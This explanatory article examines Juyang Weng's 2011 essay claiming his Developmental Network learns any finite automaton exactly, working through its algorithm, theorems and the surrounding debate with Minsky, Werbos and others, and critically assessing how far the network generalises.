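# Juyang Weng's essay "Why Have We Passed 'Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well'?"

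## What the essay claims and the criticism it answers

*Why Have We Passed “Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well”?* (2011) is an essay by Juyang Weng, a computer scientist then at Michigan State University, where he was a professor and worked on machines that learn from their own sensing and acting. It answers an old complaint that artificial neural networks, computer models built from many simple units with adjustable connections, recognise patterns but handle abstract knowledge badly. Weng concludes that the complaint no longer holds. He argues that a new kind of network he had designed, the Developmental Network, can learn any finite automaton immediately and without error. A finite automaton is a machine that moves among a fixed list of states as it reads symbols, and many of the systems that critics preferred to neural networks are elaborations of finite automata. Weng reasons that a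 neural network able to reproduce any such machine abstracts at least as well as those systems do.

The essay appeared in October 2011 in the first issue of *Natural Intelligence*, the magazine of the International Neural Network Society. The editor, Soo-Young Lee, mainly wanted reviews, white papers and tutorials that readers in neighbouring disciplines could follow. Weng, who co-chaired the society's education committee, wrote for those readers. He states his three theorems in words and leaves the proofs to a separate report, which a journal was still reviewing.

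### Kittens, young cats and state equivalence

At each step a finite automaton is in one state, reads one symbol and moves to a next state that depends on those two things alone. Textbooks usually present it as a device that accepts or rejects a string of symbols. Weng uses a variant that outputs its current state instead. His example reads English words one at a time and has four states:

| State | Meaning |
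|---|---|
| z1 | start |
| z2 | "young" |
| z3 | "kitten" or equivalent |
| z4 | "kitten looks" or equivalent |

From the start state, z1, the word "young" moves the machine to z2, and "cat" then moves it to z3. The word "kitten" moves it directly from z1 to z3. Weng also writes that every input except "young" leads from z1 back to z1, which would rule out the "kitten" step, but the rest of his example depends on that step. From z3, either "looks" or "stares" leads to z4.

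Once the machine is in z3, nothing in it records which route it took. A little notation shows why this matters. Write δ(s, w) for the state the machine reaches from state s after reading the string w, and call two strings x and y equivalent if δ(z1, x) = δ(z1, y). Then for any continuation w,

δ(z1, xw) = δ(δ(z1, x), w) = δ(δ(z1, y), w) = δ(z1, yw).

Equivalent strings stay equivalent when the same words are added to both. "Young cat" and "kitten" both end in state z3, so "young cat stares" and "kitten stares" must also end in the same state, and nobody has to specify the two cases separately. The four states sort the infinitely many possible strings of words into four classes.

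In the essay, "abstraction" means that different histories lead to one state, after which the machine responds to them in the same way. This is a real form of generalisation and has the advantage of being exact, but it is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. It excludes forming new concepts, because the list of states is fixed in advance. Weng makes this point about automata, and he leaves the creativity of his own network to future work. This sense of abstraction also excludes analogy, because two things can be alike for one purpose and unlike for another, whereas two strings that share a state are interchangeable for every later purpose.

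Some rules contain variables, such as "the third item repeats the first". A person who grasps this rule can apply it to a word they have never heard. An automaton can enforce it over a fixed vocabulary by keeping separate states for each word it may have to match, but it has no state for a new word. Psychologists have argued over whether infants learn rules of this kind. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, McClelland and Plaut defend neural networks quite differently from Weng. They accept that learning carries over to a new input only if the input activates some of the units that earlier experience has shaped. But they think critics are wrong to assume that the overlap must already be present in the input itself. Their argument concerns the codes a network forms internally, which state equivalence does not address.

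### Symbolic and emergent models

Weng divides models of intelligence into two classes. The first is symbolic networks, in which a human designer chooses the nodes and gives each one its meaning, usually with a particular task in mind. These include finite automata and related probabilistic models such as hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, and Bayesian nets, which link named variables by probabilities. The second class uses emergent representations, internal codes that a system forms through its own sensing and acting, without a designer putting in concepts about the outside world or the boundaries between them. Weng counts a model that is partly handcrafted and partly emergent as symbolic.

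The more familiar contrast is between symbolic models and "connectionist" ones, meaning neural networks. Weng thinks the label "connectionist" is misleading because a Bayesian net, which is a symbolic model, is also a network with its representation spread over many nodes. He also thinks the label draws attention to the style of computation and away from the question he cares about, which is how a system could acquire its internal codes when its programmer does not know what tasks it will face.

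Weng's criticism of symbolic networks follows from this division. The person who drew the arrows in the four-state machine already knew that a kitten is a young cat, and made both phrases end in z3. Weng concludes that the designer does the abstracting and the automaton only carries out the result. Adding probabilities can place the boundary between two ambiguous nodes more accurately, but a human still decides what the nodes stand for.

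Weng also argues that a symbolic system can need too many symbols for its designer to check. If each input involves c concepts and each concept can take v values, the designer may need as many as vᶜ input symbols. With 22 concepts (shape, weight, colour, price, owner and so on) and four values each, that is 4²², or about 17.6 trillion, which is more than the number of neurons in the brain. The number of states grows in the same way. Nobody can inspect that many and decide which ones to merge, so designers write general conditions without checking every case. Weng gives this as one reason symbolic systems break down in settings their designers did not foresee.

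The charge is fair against a hand-drawn diagram but harder to apply evenly to systems that learn. A teacher who shows a network the right state at each step also decides what counts as the same, and Weng's first theorem assumes such a teacher. Weng classes ordinary feed-forward and recurrent networks as emergent, but he does not defend them. He writes that their learning is slow and inexact, "and they do not abstract well". He thus accepts the old complaint about nearly every network that existed in 2011, but claims an exception for his own network.

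### Where the slogan comes from

The sentence quoted in the essay's title is Weng's own paraphrase, a "simple sentence" to stand for criticisms that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, "and others" had put in various ways. Weng cites the 1991 *AI Magazine* reprint of Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990).

In the 1991 text Minsky wrote that purely numeric connectionist networks are "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". In the same sentence he wrote that purely symbolic systems are just as deficient, because they cannot represent the uncertain, approximate and analogical links that people use to form new hypotheses. He considered "Which approach is better?" the wrong question. He wanted larger systems that contain several kinds of representation, with managing parts that call on one kind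 where another fails. In one of his examples, two armchairs have the same shape but one is much heavier. They are equivalent for someone who wants to sit down but quite different for someone who has to carry one upstairs, so a system with a single fixed measure of similarity will get one of these cases wrong.

Minsky's complaints about networks were also more specific than the slogan. He was criticizing networks with "weak architectures", meaning large uniform nets with little built-in structure. He argued that these nets lacked adequate short-term memory, and so could not search through alternatives, parse sentences with phrases nested inside phrases, or run a procedure that calls itself. He came closest to Weng's wording when he remarked that weakly structured networks would have difficulty detecting or representing invariant abstractions. To let a network run self-calling procedures, he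 suggested giving it enough short-term memory, for instance as a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first.

Reproducing a finite automaton only partly answers that list. A network that carries the current state forward has a form of memory that the uniform nets lacked. But a finite automaton has no stack, and with a fixed number of states it can follow nested phrases only to a fixed depth. There are stronger machines for this purpose, beginning with the pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. Weng mentions these machines but sets them aside because, he says, they serve to model syntax, while meaning comes first in learning and using language. He says his network treats syntax as part of meaning. This explains why he stopped at finite automata, but it does not show that a machine without a stack can do what Minsky asked for.

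To show that people still made the complaint in 2011, Weng cites a remark by Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning who had worked on neural networks in the 1980s. Jordan was giving a talk in memory of David Rumelhart on August 3, 2011, at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). According to the obituary in APS's *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)*, Rumelhart, who had died that March, began with symbolic theories of mind, grew dissatisfied with them in the mid-1970s and turned to neural networks. By Weng's account, Jordan opened the talk by stating that neural networks do not abstract well and that he would speak about symbolic methods that day. Weng gives the remark in indirect speech, so Jordan's exact words and any qualifications are uncertain. Weng had a direct interest in the question because he had a paper at the same conference, *Three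 theorems* (2011), on brain-like networks that "logically reason and optimally generalize". His magazine essay followed two months later.

### The dispute of 2010

Weng had been making the case for more than a year by then. In 2010 he and Asim Roy of Arizona State University organised an IJCNN panel on the gap between connectionist and symbolic modelling, and Weng posted the emails that led up to it on the panel's web page, *Between Bottom-Up and Top-Down What Is “the Much in-between”?* (2010). On April 1 he wrote to a long list of experts that Minsky had once told him "a cold fact", that artificial neural networks cannot reason. He attached manuscripts on a network he then called the Epigenetic Developer, and asked the experts to point out any major flaws.

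Paul Werbos of the US National Science Foundation replied the next morning that the supposed fact was meaningless until somebody defined "artificial neural networks". If the term covers any mathematical model of neurons that signal to one another and learn, he argued, and Minsky's own brain is a network of neurons, then Minsky is saying that he himself cannot reason. In a later message, Werbos gave a definition that allows several types of neuron, each with its own internal state and its own law of change. He held that networks in this broad class could learn to reason in Minsky's sense. He thought that networks in a narrower class, in which each neuron sends a single number down its axon and nothing acts as a clock, fell short even of simple engineering systems.

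The objection applies equally to the 2011 slogan, "neural networks do not abstract well." Weng can refute the slogan with a single counterexample if it refers to every possible neural network, but he agrees with it if it refers only to the networks people were actually using.

Weng did not take up the point about definitions. He told Werbos that automata theory was what was missing between him and Minsky, and urged him to study it. That afternoon he wrote to Minsky with an example he later used in the essay. In the classic machine, he said, a human specifies that "young cat" and "kitten" are equivalent, while his network could develop such equivalences for itself, though for the time being it needed a teacher to supervise its motor output. On April 3 he told Minsky that the criticisms had prompted him "to successfully solve this problem" over more than twenty years of work. By April 12 he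 was telling the panel that the period when neural networks could not reason well was over.

Minsky took part in the exchange but asked for his messages to be removed. Weng replaced them with passages from the *AI Magazine* article, so the text does not show what Minsky thought of the proposed solution. Werbos objected to Weng's use of Minsky, writing on April 5 that he was amazed that, after this discussion, anyone would still cite Minsky "as endorsing a position he does not endorse". The article largely supports Werbos. Weng did not invent the criticism, since Minsky did hold that purely numeric networks reason badly, but "cannot reason" is a much stronger claim. Weng himself traced it to talks he had heard at MIT and acknowledged that the printed version was milder.

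Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist on the panel who was president of the society when the essay came out, questioned the other half of Weng's case, the contrast with handcrafted models. He wrote on April 27 that many cognitive models already learned, some of them autonomously, and that Weng's was not the first. Weng replied with the example of speech recognition, in which a designer picks sets of phonemes and words and trains one hidden Markov model for each phoneme and each word. The models learn from data, but the designer sets the boundaries between phonemes, and between phonemes and words. Sun had also asked whether Weng planned to prove his broader claims, or at least support them with "plenty of empirical evidence". Weng answered that the proof of feasibility was already done, in theory and in experiments, although what his laboratory had been able to show was still simple.

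The claim changed between the emails and the essay. In April 2010 Weng told Werbos that by reasoning Minsky meant goal-directed search, in which the goal may change all the time. By October 2011 the verb in the slogan was "abstract", and success meant reproducing a finite automaton, a standard that is far more definite than goal-directed search and much easier to check.

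## How to build a network that reproduces a finite automaton

A Developmental Network (DN) has three areas. X receives sensory input, Z produces motor output, and Y lies between them, with connections to and from both. Z also serves as an input, because a teacher can impose a firing pattern on it, and Z's pattern feeds back into Y at the next step. Nobody outside the network can set Y directly, and Weng compares Y to a brain inside a closed skull. The programmer writes only the developmental program, a general-purpose algorithm that grows the network and contains nothing about any particular subject. The version that learns automata is the Generative DN (GDN), which adds a neuron to Y whenever a new combination of input and state occurs.

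### The algorithm

A network works with numbers, so each of the automaton's symbols needs a numerical code. An input symbol becomes an image in X, which is a list of pixel brightnesses. In Weng's drawing, the word "young" lights up pixels 2 and 4. A state becomes a firing pattern in Z, where each neuron either fires (1) or stays silent (0). Four Z neurons are enough for the four states of the kitten automaton, with z2 coded as (0, 1, 0, 0). The programmer does not need to know these codes in advance, because in a robot the images would come from its sensors and the Z patterns from its own movements.

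Each Y neuron stores one image, x′, and one state pattern, z′. When an image x arrives while Z holds the pattern z, the neuron computes its pre-response, a score for how well the new pair matches the stored one. Weng first scales x and z separately to length 1, so that a large image cannot drown out a small state pattern. He then joins them into one vector, which has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, and divides by √2 to bring the length back to 1. He treats the stored pair in the same way. The pre-response r is the inner product of the two resulting vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Each vector carries a factor of 1/√2, so

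r = ½ [cos(x′, x) + cos(z′, z)], where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The image and the state each contribute half of the score, and r reaches 1 only when both point in the same direction as the stored ones. A uniformly brighter copy of a stored image still scores 1, which Weng wants because the same object can appear under different lighting. In *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* (2015), he writes the formula without the half. If that version were used with the essay's cutoff of 0.9999, a familiar state with a completely unrelated image would score 1 and count as a match.

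The Y neuron with the highest score wins, and the others do not fire. If the best score is below 0.9999, the network adds a Y neuron that stores the current pair. The new neuron matches that pair perfectly, so it wins. The winner fires with the value 1 whatever its score was.

At the next update the signal reaches Z. If the combination was new, the teacher imposes the correct next state on Z, and the network links the firing Y neuron to the firing Z neurons by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both its ends fire together. For a neuron that is firing for the nth time, with weights v and normalised input p, the rule is

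v ← ((n − 1)/n) v + (1/n) p.

This is a running average, so after n firings v is the mean of the n inputs that accompanied them. Y neurons update their stored pairs by the same rule. Neurons that do not fire keep their weights, so learning one transition does not overwrite another. If the combination is familiar, the Z neuron that best matches the activity in Y fires without a teacher.

### Teaching the kitten automaton

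Three transitions are enough to show how the algorithm works. Suppose X has three pixels, with "kitten" coded as (1, 0, 0), "well" as (0, 1, 0) and "looks" as (0, 0, 1), and Y starts empty.

The teacher sets Z to the start state z1 and shows "kitten". The network has nothing to compare this with, so it creates neuron Y1 to store "kitten" together with z1. The teacher then imposes z3 on Z, and the connection from Y1 to the z3 neuron takes the value 1.

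The teacher next sets Z to z3 and shows "well". Y1 scores 0 because it stored a different image and a different state, so the network adds Y2. The word "well" keeps the automaton in z3, so the teacher imposes z3 again. The z3 neuron has now fired once with Y1 and once with Y2, so its weights become ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (½, ½).

Finally, the teacher sets Z to z3 and shows "looks". Y2 matches the state but not the image, so it scores ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. This is below 0.9999, so the network adds Y3, and the teacher imposes z4. Even if each word lit two pixels and "well" and "looks" shared one, their cosine would be 0.5 and Y2 would score 0.75, which is still too low.

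The teacher now puts the network back in z1 and shows "kitten well looks" without any further help. The network has never met this sequence. Its Y neurons score as follows:

| State in Z | Word shown | Y1 (kitten, z1) | Y2 (well, z3) | Y3 (looks, z3) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | "kitten" | 1 | 0 | 0 | z3 |
| z3 | "well" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | z3 |
| z3 | "looks" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | z4 |

The match in Z is imperfect in the first two rows. When Y2 fires alone, the cosine between z3's weights (½, ½, 0) and the pattern (0, 1, 0) is about 0.71. No other Z neuron is connected to Y2, so z3 still wins. The cosine shrinks as more transitions lead to the same state. With a hundred transitions, taught equally often, it would be 0.1. Weng allows for this in his proof by setting the threshold for firing in Z at "machine zero", just high enough to exclude a computer's rounding errors.

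The same three neurons also handle "kitten well well looks", even with a thousand "wells". They cannot handle "young cat", because nobody has taught them "young" from z1 or "cat" from z2. After those two lessons, "young cat" would also lead to z3, and everything the network had learned about kittens would immediately apply to young cats. Weng explicitly states in 2015 that the network is equivalent only to the part of the automaton that the teacher has demonstrated so far.

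### Theorem 1 and why it holds

According to Weng's Theorem 1, the developmental program can grow a GDN that simulates any given finite automaton, provided a teacher supervises Z whenever the network observes a new transition. The network needs to be taught each transition only once and learns it within two updates, one for the signal to pass through Y and one for it to pass through Z. Y ends up with one neuron per transition. The network then acts without error, even on the infinitely many sequences it has not observed but that the automaton's designer meant to be equivalent to ones it has observed.

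Suppose Z holds the correct code for the current state and X holds the code for the next input. If the network has learned this transition, some Y neuron has stored this exact pair and scores 1. Every other Y neuron has stored a different pair and scores less. Only the highest-scoring Y neuron fires, and its output connections lead only to the Z neurons that the teacher made fire when the network learned the transition. Z therefore holds the correct code for the next state, so the same argument applies to the following input and, by induction, to sequences of any length. Small errors cannot build up because every Z neuron ends each step at 0 or 1.

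The argument holds only if the symbols have sufficiently different codes. Two images shown in the same state count as different only if their cosine is below 0.9998, an angle of more than about 1.1 degrees. Otherwise, the network treats the second image as the first and never creates a neuron for it. A person who picks the codes can easily make them different enough. The network also depends on its teacher being present and correct. Weng's algorithm for Z requires supervision whenever Y has just grown, with no alternative if the teacher is absent, and the network memorizes a wrong lesson as exactly as a correct one.

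The proofs were still under review in 2011. Weng published them at a conference in 2013 and then in a journal article, *Brain as an Emergent Finite Automaton* (2015). He credits Hao Ye, a proofreader at Fudan University, with finding two gaps, which he says he has since filled. A reader can check at least Theorem 1 by hand.

Its simplicity also makes one of Weng's larger claims doubtful. Weng writes that the network "does not just do rote learning", because it can apply one piece of knowledge from a teacher to infinitely many sequences. He adds that conventional databases cannot do this however much memory they have. That is true of a database that stores whole sequences, but a table with three entries, each listing a state, a word and the next state, would also get "kitten well looks" right if a program looked up each word in turn and carried the resulting state forward. The transfer to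 new sequences comes from feeding the state back. Within the limits of Theorem 1, the GDN behaves like such a table.

### What earlier networks could do

Weng compares his result with two constructions from the 1990s. Paolo Frasconi and colleagues, in *Unified Integration of Explicit Knowledge and Learning by Example in Recurrent Networks* (1995), wrote the rules of an automaton directly into a network's connections. By Weng's account, they used a layer of logical AND units followed by a layer of OR units, and had to encode the states so that any two successive states differ in a single digit. A transition from a state to itself, such as "well" in the kitten automaton, breaks that requirement, so they added an intermediate state. Weng describes this network as programmed and not learned. That is right for the automaton part, but Frasconi's group then used examples to refine what the rules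 left uncertain, and tried the method on speech recognition.

Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), also set the weights from a complete list of transitions. Their units multiply state signals by input signals, and Weng objects that there seems to be no evidence that biological neurons do this. The units respond on a continuous scale, so small deviations can accumulate until the network no longer represents the correct state, a problem the GDN avoids by design. Omlin and Giles proved that sufficiently strong weights keep the states distinct for strings of any length. Their network also needs fewer neurons than Weng's, because the number of neurons grows with the number of states rather than transitions, although the number of weights still grows with the number of transitions.

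*Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (2025) gives a construction for feed-forward networks, which have no loops and so cannot feed a state back. Each successive layer carries out the next step of the automaton, and the result is exact for strings of finite length. The GDN uses the same Y neurons at every step, so a longer string does not require a larger network.

The essay does not mention a much older literature that bears more directly on its title. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simple on-off neurons. The logician Stephen Kleene asked which kinds of events such a network could recognise by firing a certain neuron, and which kinds any finite automaton could recognise by entering a certain state. Kleene (1951) answered this for the RAND Corporation in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, which he published more widely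 in 1956. Networks and automata can both recognise what he called regular events, patterns built from single inputs by joining, choosing and repeating. Kleene also gave an example of an event that neither can recognise.

Minsky then proved the half of the equivalence that Weng needs by showing, in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, how to turn any finite-state machine into a network of McCulloch-Pitts neurons. *Minsky's neural automata*, a chapter of Mikel Forcada's online book on networks and automata, calls the theorem crucial to the field that connects the two. Minsky's network has a unit for each pairing of a state with an input symbol, and the unit fires when both are present. A Y neuron in the GDN does the same. So when Minsky complained in 1990 that purely numeric networks reason badly, he cannot have meant that no network could simulate a finite automaton,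 because he had already shown how to build such a network.

Kvasnicka and Pospichal (2013) draw a conclusion similar to Weng's from these old theorems. Any network of logical neurons has an equivalent finite-state machine and any finite-state machine has an equivalent recurrent network, so they regard the symbolic and subsymbolic approaches to the mind as equivalent too. This inference is hasty, because two machines can behave identically even if one was much harder to obtain. But if simulating an automaton is enough to refute "neural networks do not abstract well", the refutation has existed since at least 1967. Weng's argument therefore has to depend on how his network learns.

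Earlier networks had also learned automata. Giles and colleagues, in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), trained networks on strings of symbols labeled only by whether they belonged to a small grammar. The labels didn't specify which state the network should be in or how many states there were. Training usually took around a hundred passes through the examples. The researchers then grouped the network's internal activity into regions, treated each region as a state and read off an automaton, which sometimes classified new strings better than the network it came from.

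Weng's network needs far fewer lessons, only one per transition, but the two networks solve different problems. Giles's network had to discover the states, whereas Weng's teacher supplies the state before and after every transition. Weng points to this difference in the abstract of his 2011 conference paper, where he blames the "non-calibrated internal states" of other recurrent networks for their failure to generalise. He puts the state in Z, where a teacher can see and correct it. This makes immediate learning possible, but the teacher has to decide which phrases belong together.

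Weng acknowledged in 2015 that he was not the first to relate networks to automata, and that earlier networks had some of the properties he lists. He names adaptive resonance theory (ART) and Growing Neural Gas as earlier methods that grew a network to fit its experience, and says his own network differs because it takes actions as input and keeps track of a state. Michael I. Jordan had already described feeding output back as input in a 1986 paper that the essay cites only in passing. Weng's contribution was to combine these ideas so that a network learns an automaton one transition at a time, while the automaton is running, from any sufficiently distinct codes. Frasconi's and Omlin's methods needed the complete list of transitions to start.

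### The number of neurons

Weng claims that his network needs far fewer units to represent states than a symbolic model with a separate symbol for each state. He divides Z into zones, one for each concept, such as an object's type or location. If a concept has four possible values, its zone has four neurons, of which at most one fires. If none fires, the concept does not matter at that moment, so each zone has five possible states. With n such concepts, 4n neurons can represent 5ⁿ patterns. For the 22 concepts in his example of the input problem, Z needs 88 neurons, while the symbolic model would need 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion, symbols.

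The saving is real but has little to do with neural networks, because a conventional program can store the same state as 22 variables with five options each, which takes 52 binary digits. A designer needs 2.4 quadrillion symbols only if every combination gets its own name.

The saving does not extend to Y, because each Y neuron responds to a complete state and a complete image. Suppose all 22 zones are active and the network meets a familiar image in a state that differs from a stored one in a single concept, such as the cat's owner. The two state patterns share 21 of their 22 firing neurons, so their cosine is 21/22 and the pre-response is ½(1 + 21/22), or about 0.977. This is below 0.9999, so the network adds a neuron and needs a new lesson, even if the owner makes no difference to what should happen next. To learn the response to just one image in every possible state, Y would need 2.4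 quadrillion neurons, nearly 28,000 times as many as the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. At one lesson per second, the teaching would take about 75 million years.

Weng had used the same comparison with the brain against symbolic models. He defends his own network by arguing that a learner stores only what it meets. Each DN learns one automaton in its lifetime, and he likens different automata to different careers, since many networks could share common knowledge and become experts in different subjects. He also notes that a camera running at 30 frames per second produces a finite number of images by any given age. This limits how much the network can grow. Even if every frame required a new neuron, 80 years of 16-hour days would produce about 50 billion neurons, fewer than a human brain has, although each would have to store an entire image.

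This answers the objection that the network could never fit in a brain. It also limits what "any finite automaton" can mean in practice, because the network learns only as much of an automaton as a teacher has time to demonstrate. The designer of a symbolic system can cover every cat owner with one rule that ignores the owner, but the GDN of Theorem 1 cannot be given such a rule and has to learn the cases one by one.

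## How to judge what the network generalises to

A network that has learned the kitten automaton can receive two kinds of new input. The first is familiar words in an order it wasn't taught, such as "kitten well well looks". State equivalence gives the right answer for these sequences, however long they are. The second is a familiar word presented as an unfamiliar image, because the picture is smudged or the object has turned. State equivalence doesn't help here, because the network has to match the image to a word before any state can change, and it can only do that by comparing the image with the ones already stored in Y.

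Theorem 1 deals with new sequences, and Weng offers two further theorems for new images. In Theorem 2, the network has learned its automaton and stopped learning, but it keeps running and receives images that were never part of the automaton. Weng states that it "generalizes optimally", meaning that it produces the maximum-likelihood responses and actions given what it learned from the automaton.

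While a GDN is growing, it adds a neuron and needs a teacher whenever the best match scores below 0.9999, so it treats a slightly smudged image of "young" as something new to learn. The strict cutoff that makes Theorem 1 exact therefore also prevents a growing network from generalising to new images. Once the network is frozen, it uses the best-matching stored pair, whatever its score.

### A smudged word

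Weng's drawing shows the word "young" as two bright pixels, numbers 2 and 4. Suppose a frozen network is in the start state z1, where it once learned this word. The pre-response is half the cosine between the images plus half the cosine between the states. The states match perfectly, so every image below gets 0.5 from the state.

| Image shown | Bright pixels | Cosine with stored image | Pre-response |
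|---|---|---|---|
| "young" as taught | 2, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| one extra pixel | 2, 4, 6 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| one pixel missing | 2 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| one pixel moved | 2, 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| whole word shifted by one pixel | 3, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the extra pixel, the cosine is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82, and half of 1.82 is 0.91. The network handles this kind of damage well unless another stored word fits better.

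The last row is more worrying because the shifted word shares no bright pixel with the stored one, although a person would call it the same picture in a slightly different place. Its score of 0.5 comes entirely from the state, and every unrelated word stored with z1 scores at least 0.5 too. If one of those words is coded by pixels 5 and 7, it scores 0.75 and wins, and the network responds to "young" as if it were that word.

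Weng knew that a single layer of stored images would not solve this. In the emails for the 2010 IJCNN panel, he told Minsky that his three-layer network could recognise a pattern in a more complicated setting, but needed some experience of different locations, sizes and viewing angles. Networks with more internal areas were supposed to infer cases they had never seen, though he said this ability was "yet to be further explored and demonstrated".

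A frozen network can also go wrong on a clear image if the teacher skipped that combination of image and state. Suppose the network never saw "young" in state z3. The neuron that stored "young" with z1 matches only the image, and the neuron that stored "looks" with z3 matches only the state, so both score 0.5. One leads to z2 and the other to z4. Weng's formula picks the highest score and has no rule for ties, so the outcome depends on how the network was programmed, or on a stray pixel that two words have in common.

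Similarity between states can still be useful. In the earlier example with 22 concepts, a growing network needed a new lesson whenever the cat had a different owner, whereas a frozen network gives the response it learned for the old owner. That response is sensible if the owner is irrelevant, but wrong if the question was whom to telephone. The score is the same in both cases, which was Minsky's point about the two armchairs.

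### What "optimal" means here

Maximum likelihood means choosing the answer under which the observed data would have been most probable. To apply it, one needs some assumption about how the data arise. Weng's essay leaves the proofs to his technical report, but a simple assumption is enough to show how the pieces fit. Suppose that each stored pair vᵢ is the centre of a cloud of possible inputs p, and that the probability of an input falls off with its angle from the centre in the same way for every cloud:

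P(p | i) = C exp(κ vᵢ · p), with κ > 0.

C and κ are the same for all neurons, so the probability is greatest for the neuron with the largest pre-response, vᵢ · p. The neuron that wins the competition is therefore also the maximum-likelihood answer.

Whether the network generalises correctly depends on whether the assumption suits the images. An image of a cat from behind may be closer in angle to a stored image of a cushion than to one of a cat's face. The network would then answer "cushion", which would still be optimal in the maximum-likelihood sense. The rule also leaves out how common each object is. If cats outnumber cushions a hundred to one in that room, a Bayesian would lean towards the cat, while maximum likelihood depends only on the match.

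Weng's claim of optimality is relative to the network's number of neurons and the "limited amount and quality of the learning experience so far". He repeats these conditions in the abstract of the 2015 article with the proofs, which refers to limited computational resources and limited past experience. So "optimal" means best among networks with the same memories, number of neurons and measure of similarity. It does not predict how often the network will be right. Two networks could both satisfy Theorem 2, yet one could score 95% and the other 30% on the same photographs because the first had better examples to learn from.

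Weng grants that the probability estimates in symbolic models usually draw a better boundary between ambiguous cases than "the straight nearest neighbor rule", which gives each new item the label of the most similar stored one. But a GDN that stops learning after one lesson per transition uses exactly that rule, with similarity measured by angle. So Theorem 2 does not show that his network sorts images any better than the probabilistic models do.

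The network also has only one winner in Y. This sort of arrangement came up in June 2011 in the emails for another panel, for which *Brain-Mind Architectures* (Weng and Roy, 2011) had asked whether the brain reasons like a complex finite automaton. The discussion had turned to single brain cells that respond to one familiar person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. Jay McClelland, the psychologist whose defence of neural networks came up earlier, argued that intelligence would be too narrow if it relied on dedicated neurons for each familiar item. Many things are new, he wrote, and people deal with them by using what they know about similar things. For example, a model of letter perception he had built with Rumelhart can handle an invented but word-like string because the units for many similar real words all contribute to the output.

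McClelland's argument applies to the GDN, though he was not writing about it. In the version Weng uses for his theorems, a neuron that scores 0.90 contributes nothing if another scores 0.91. Weng's general design lets several top-scoring neurons fire at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1, which would allow some borrowing. In his reply, Weng agreed with McClelland's points in general but thought them too weak to rule out symbolic models. He said a defender of those models could claim that they borrow too, through the probabilities that link their symbols. His own objection was that a fixed set of hand-picked symbols has only a finite number of combinations, and many new things fall outside them.

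### Learning after the neurons run out

Theorem 3 covers a network that runs out of new Y neurons just as it finishes learning the automaton but keeps adjusting the ones it has. Weng writes that such a network "thinks" optimally, again in the sense of maximum likelihood, given its limited resources, the skills it learned from the automaton and what it has learned since.

The learning rule does not guarantee that the network keeps its exact skills as it adds to them. Suppose the network has stored two words with z1. "Young" has pixels 2 and 4 and leads to z2, while "kitten" has pixels 4 and 5 and leads to z3. The network, back in z1, now receives an unfamiliar picture with pixels 2, 6, 7 and 8. The "young" neuron shares one pixel with the picture and scores 0.68, against 0.5 for "kitten". No new neuron is available, so "young" wins, and the running-average rule moves its stored image towards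 the picture.

After six such showings, the stored image is one part "young" to six parts unfamiliar picture. When the network is then shown a clean "young", the "young" neuron scores 0.743, while the "kitten" neuron, which has not changed and shares pixel 4 with "young", scores 0.75. The network therefore goes to z3 and treats "young" as "kitten", a mistake it could not have made when it finished learning the automaton. Imposing the right state on Z after every showing of the picture would not have prevented this, because the drift happens in Y, which a teacher cannot set.

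The example uses deliberately small numbers, and a network with many neurons and well-separated codes would be much harder to disrupt. Averaging also helps, since a neuron exposed to many smudged versions of a word comes to represent fairly well what they share. For instance, after one showing of "young" with the extra pixel, its neuron's score for that image rises from 0.91 to 0.98, while its score for the clean word falls from 1 to 0.98. But the example shows that the error-free performance in Theorem 1 does not extend to Theorem 3. The result is optimal given the neurons' current state, even if they have lost part of the automaton.

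### Who does the abstracting?

The most serious objection to the essay is that its criticism of symbolic networks also applies to the GDN. The GDN's teacher decides that "young cat" and "kitten" belong together, just as the designer of an automaton does.

Suppose another teacher uses z3 for "young cat" and a new state, z5, for "kitten". The same program would learn this just as quickly and exactly, but the teacher would have to give the lessons on "looks" and "stares" twice, once from each state. Even if z3 and z5 led to the same results for every possible continuation, the GDN's algorithm would not merge them; it leaves that abstraction to the teacher. Standard procedures in computer science can find and merge such redundant states in an automaton, so a machine can carry out this kind of abstraction without being told the answer.

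Weng's reply builds on his claim that the network does more than rote learning. He says each teacher supplies only "piece-meal" knowledge, which the network applies to other sequences by itself. The teaching comes from outside, through the senses and the motor area, and nothing inside the network is designed for the task. Weng imagines the automaton as the pooled knowledge of a society, which a learner picks up from many people between childhood and adulthood.

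Weng's reply rebuts the charge that he designed the answers into the network. The difference from an automaton drawn on paper is real, and it matters for a robot that has to learn things its makers never thought of. The reply is a weaker answer to the question of who does the abstracting, because it moves the decision from the programmer to the teacher. In Weng's defence, children also learn from other people that a kitten is a young cat, but a child who has learned the word will use it for the next kitten, even in a new colour and pose. Whether the GDN does the same depends on the cosine between the two images, and the state the teacher supplied cannot make those images more similar.

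Weng saw supervision as temporary. He told Minsky in 2010 that the network could also learn from rewards and punishments (reinforcement learning). This would remove the need to dictate every state, but the network would no longer meet the conditions of Theorem 1.

### Experiments with text

The essay's short section on experiments has no figures. Weng says the results were hard to understand without his theory, and he presents them as support for it. They come from several related networks his laboratory built between 2008 and 2010, before he published the three theorems.

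*Complex text processing by the temporal context machines* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to testing Theorem 1. It used a network that takes in a stream of words and has abstract meanings imposed at its motor end. The network first learned which words were synonyms in which contexts. It then recognised every new sentence that could be formed by swapping synonyms.

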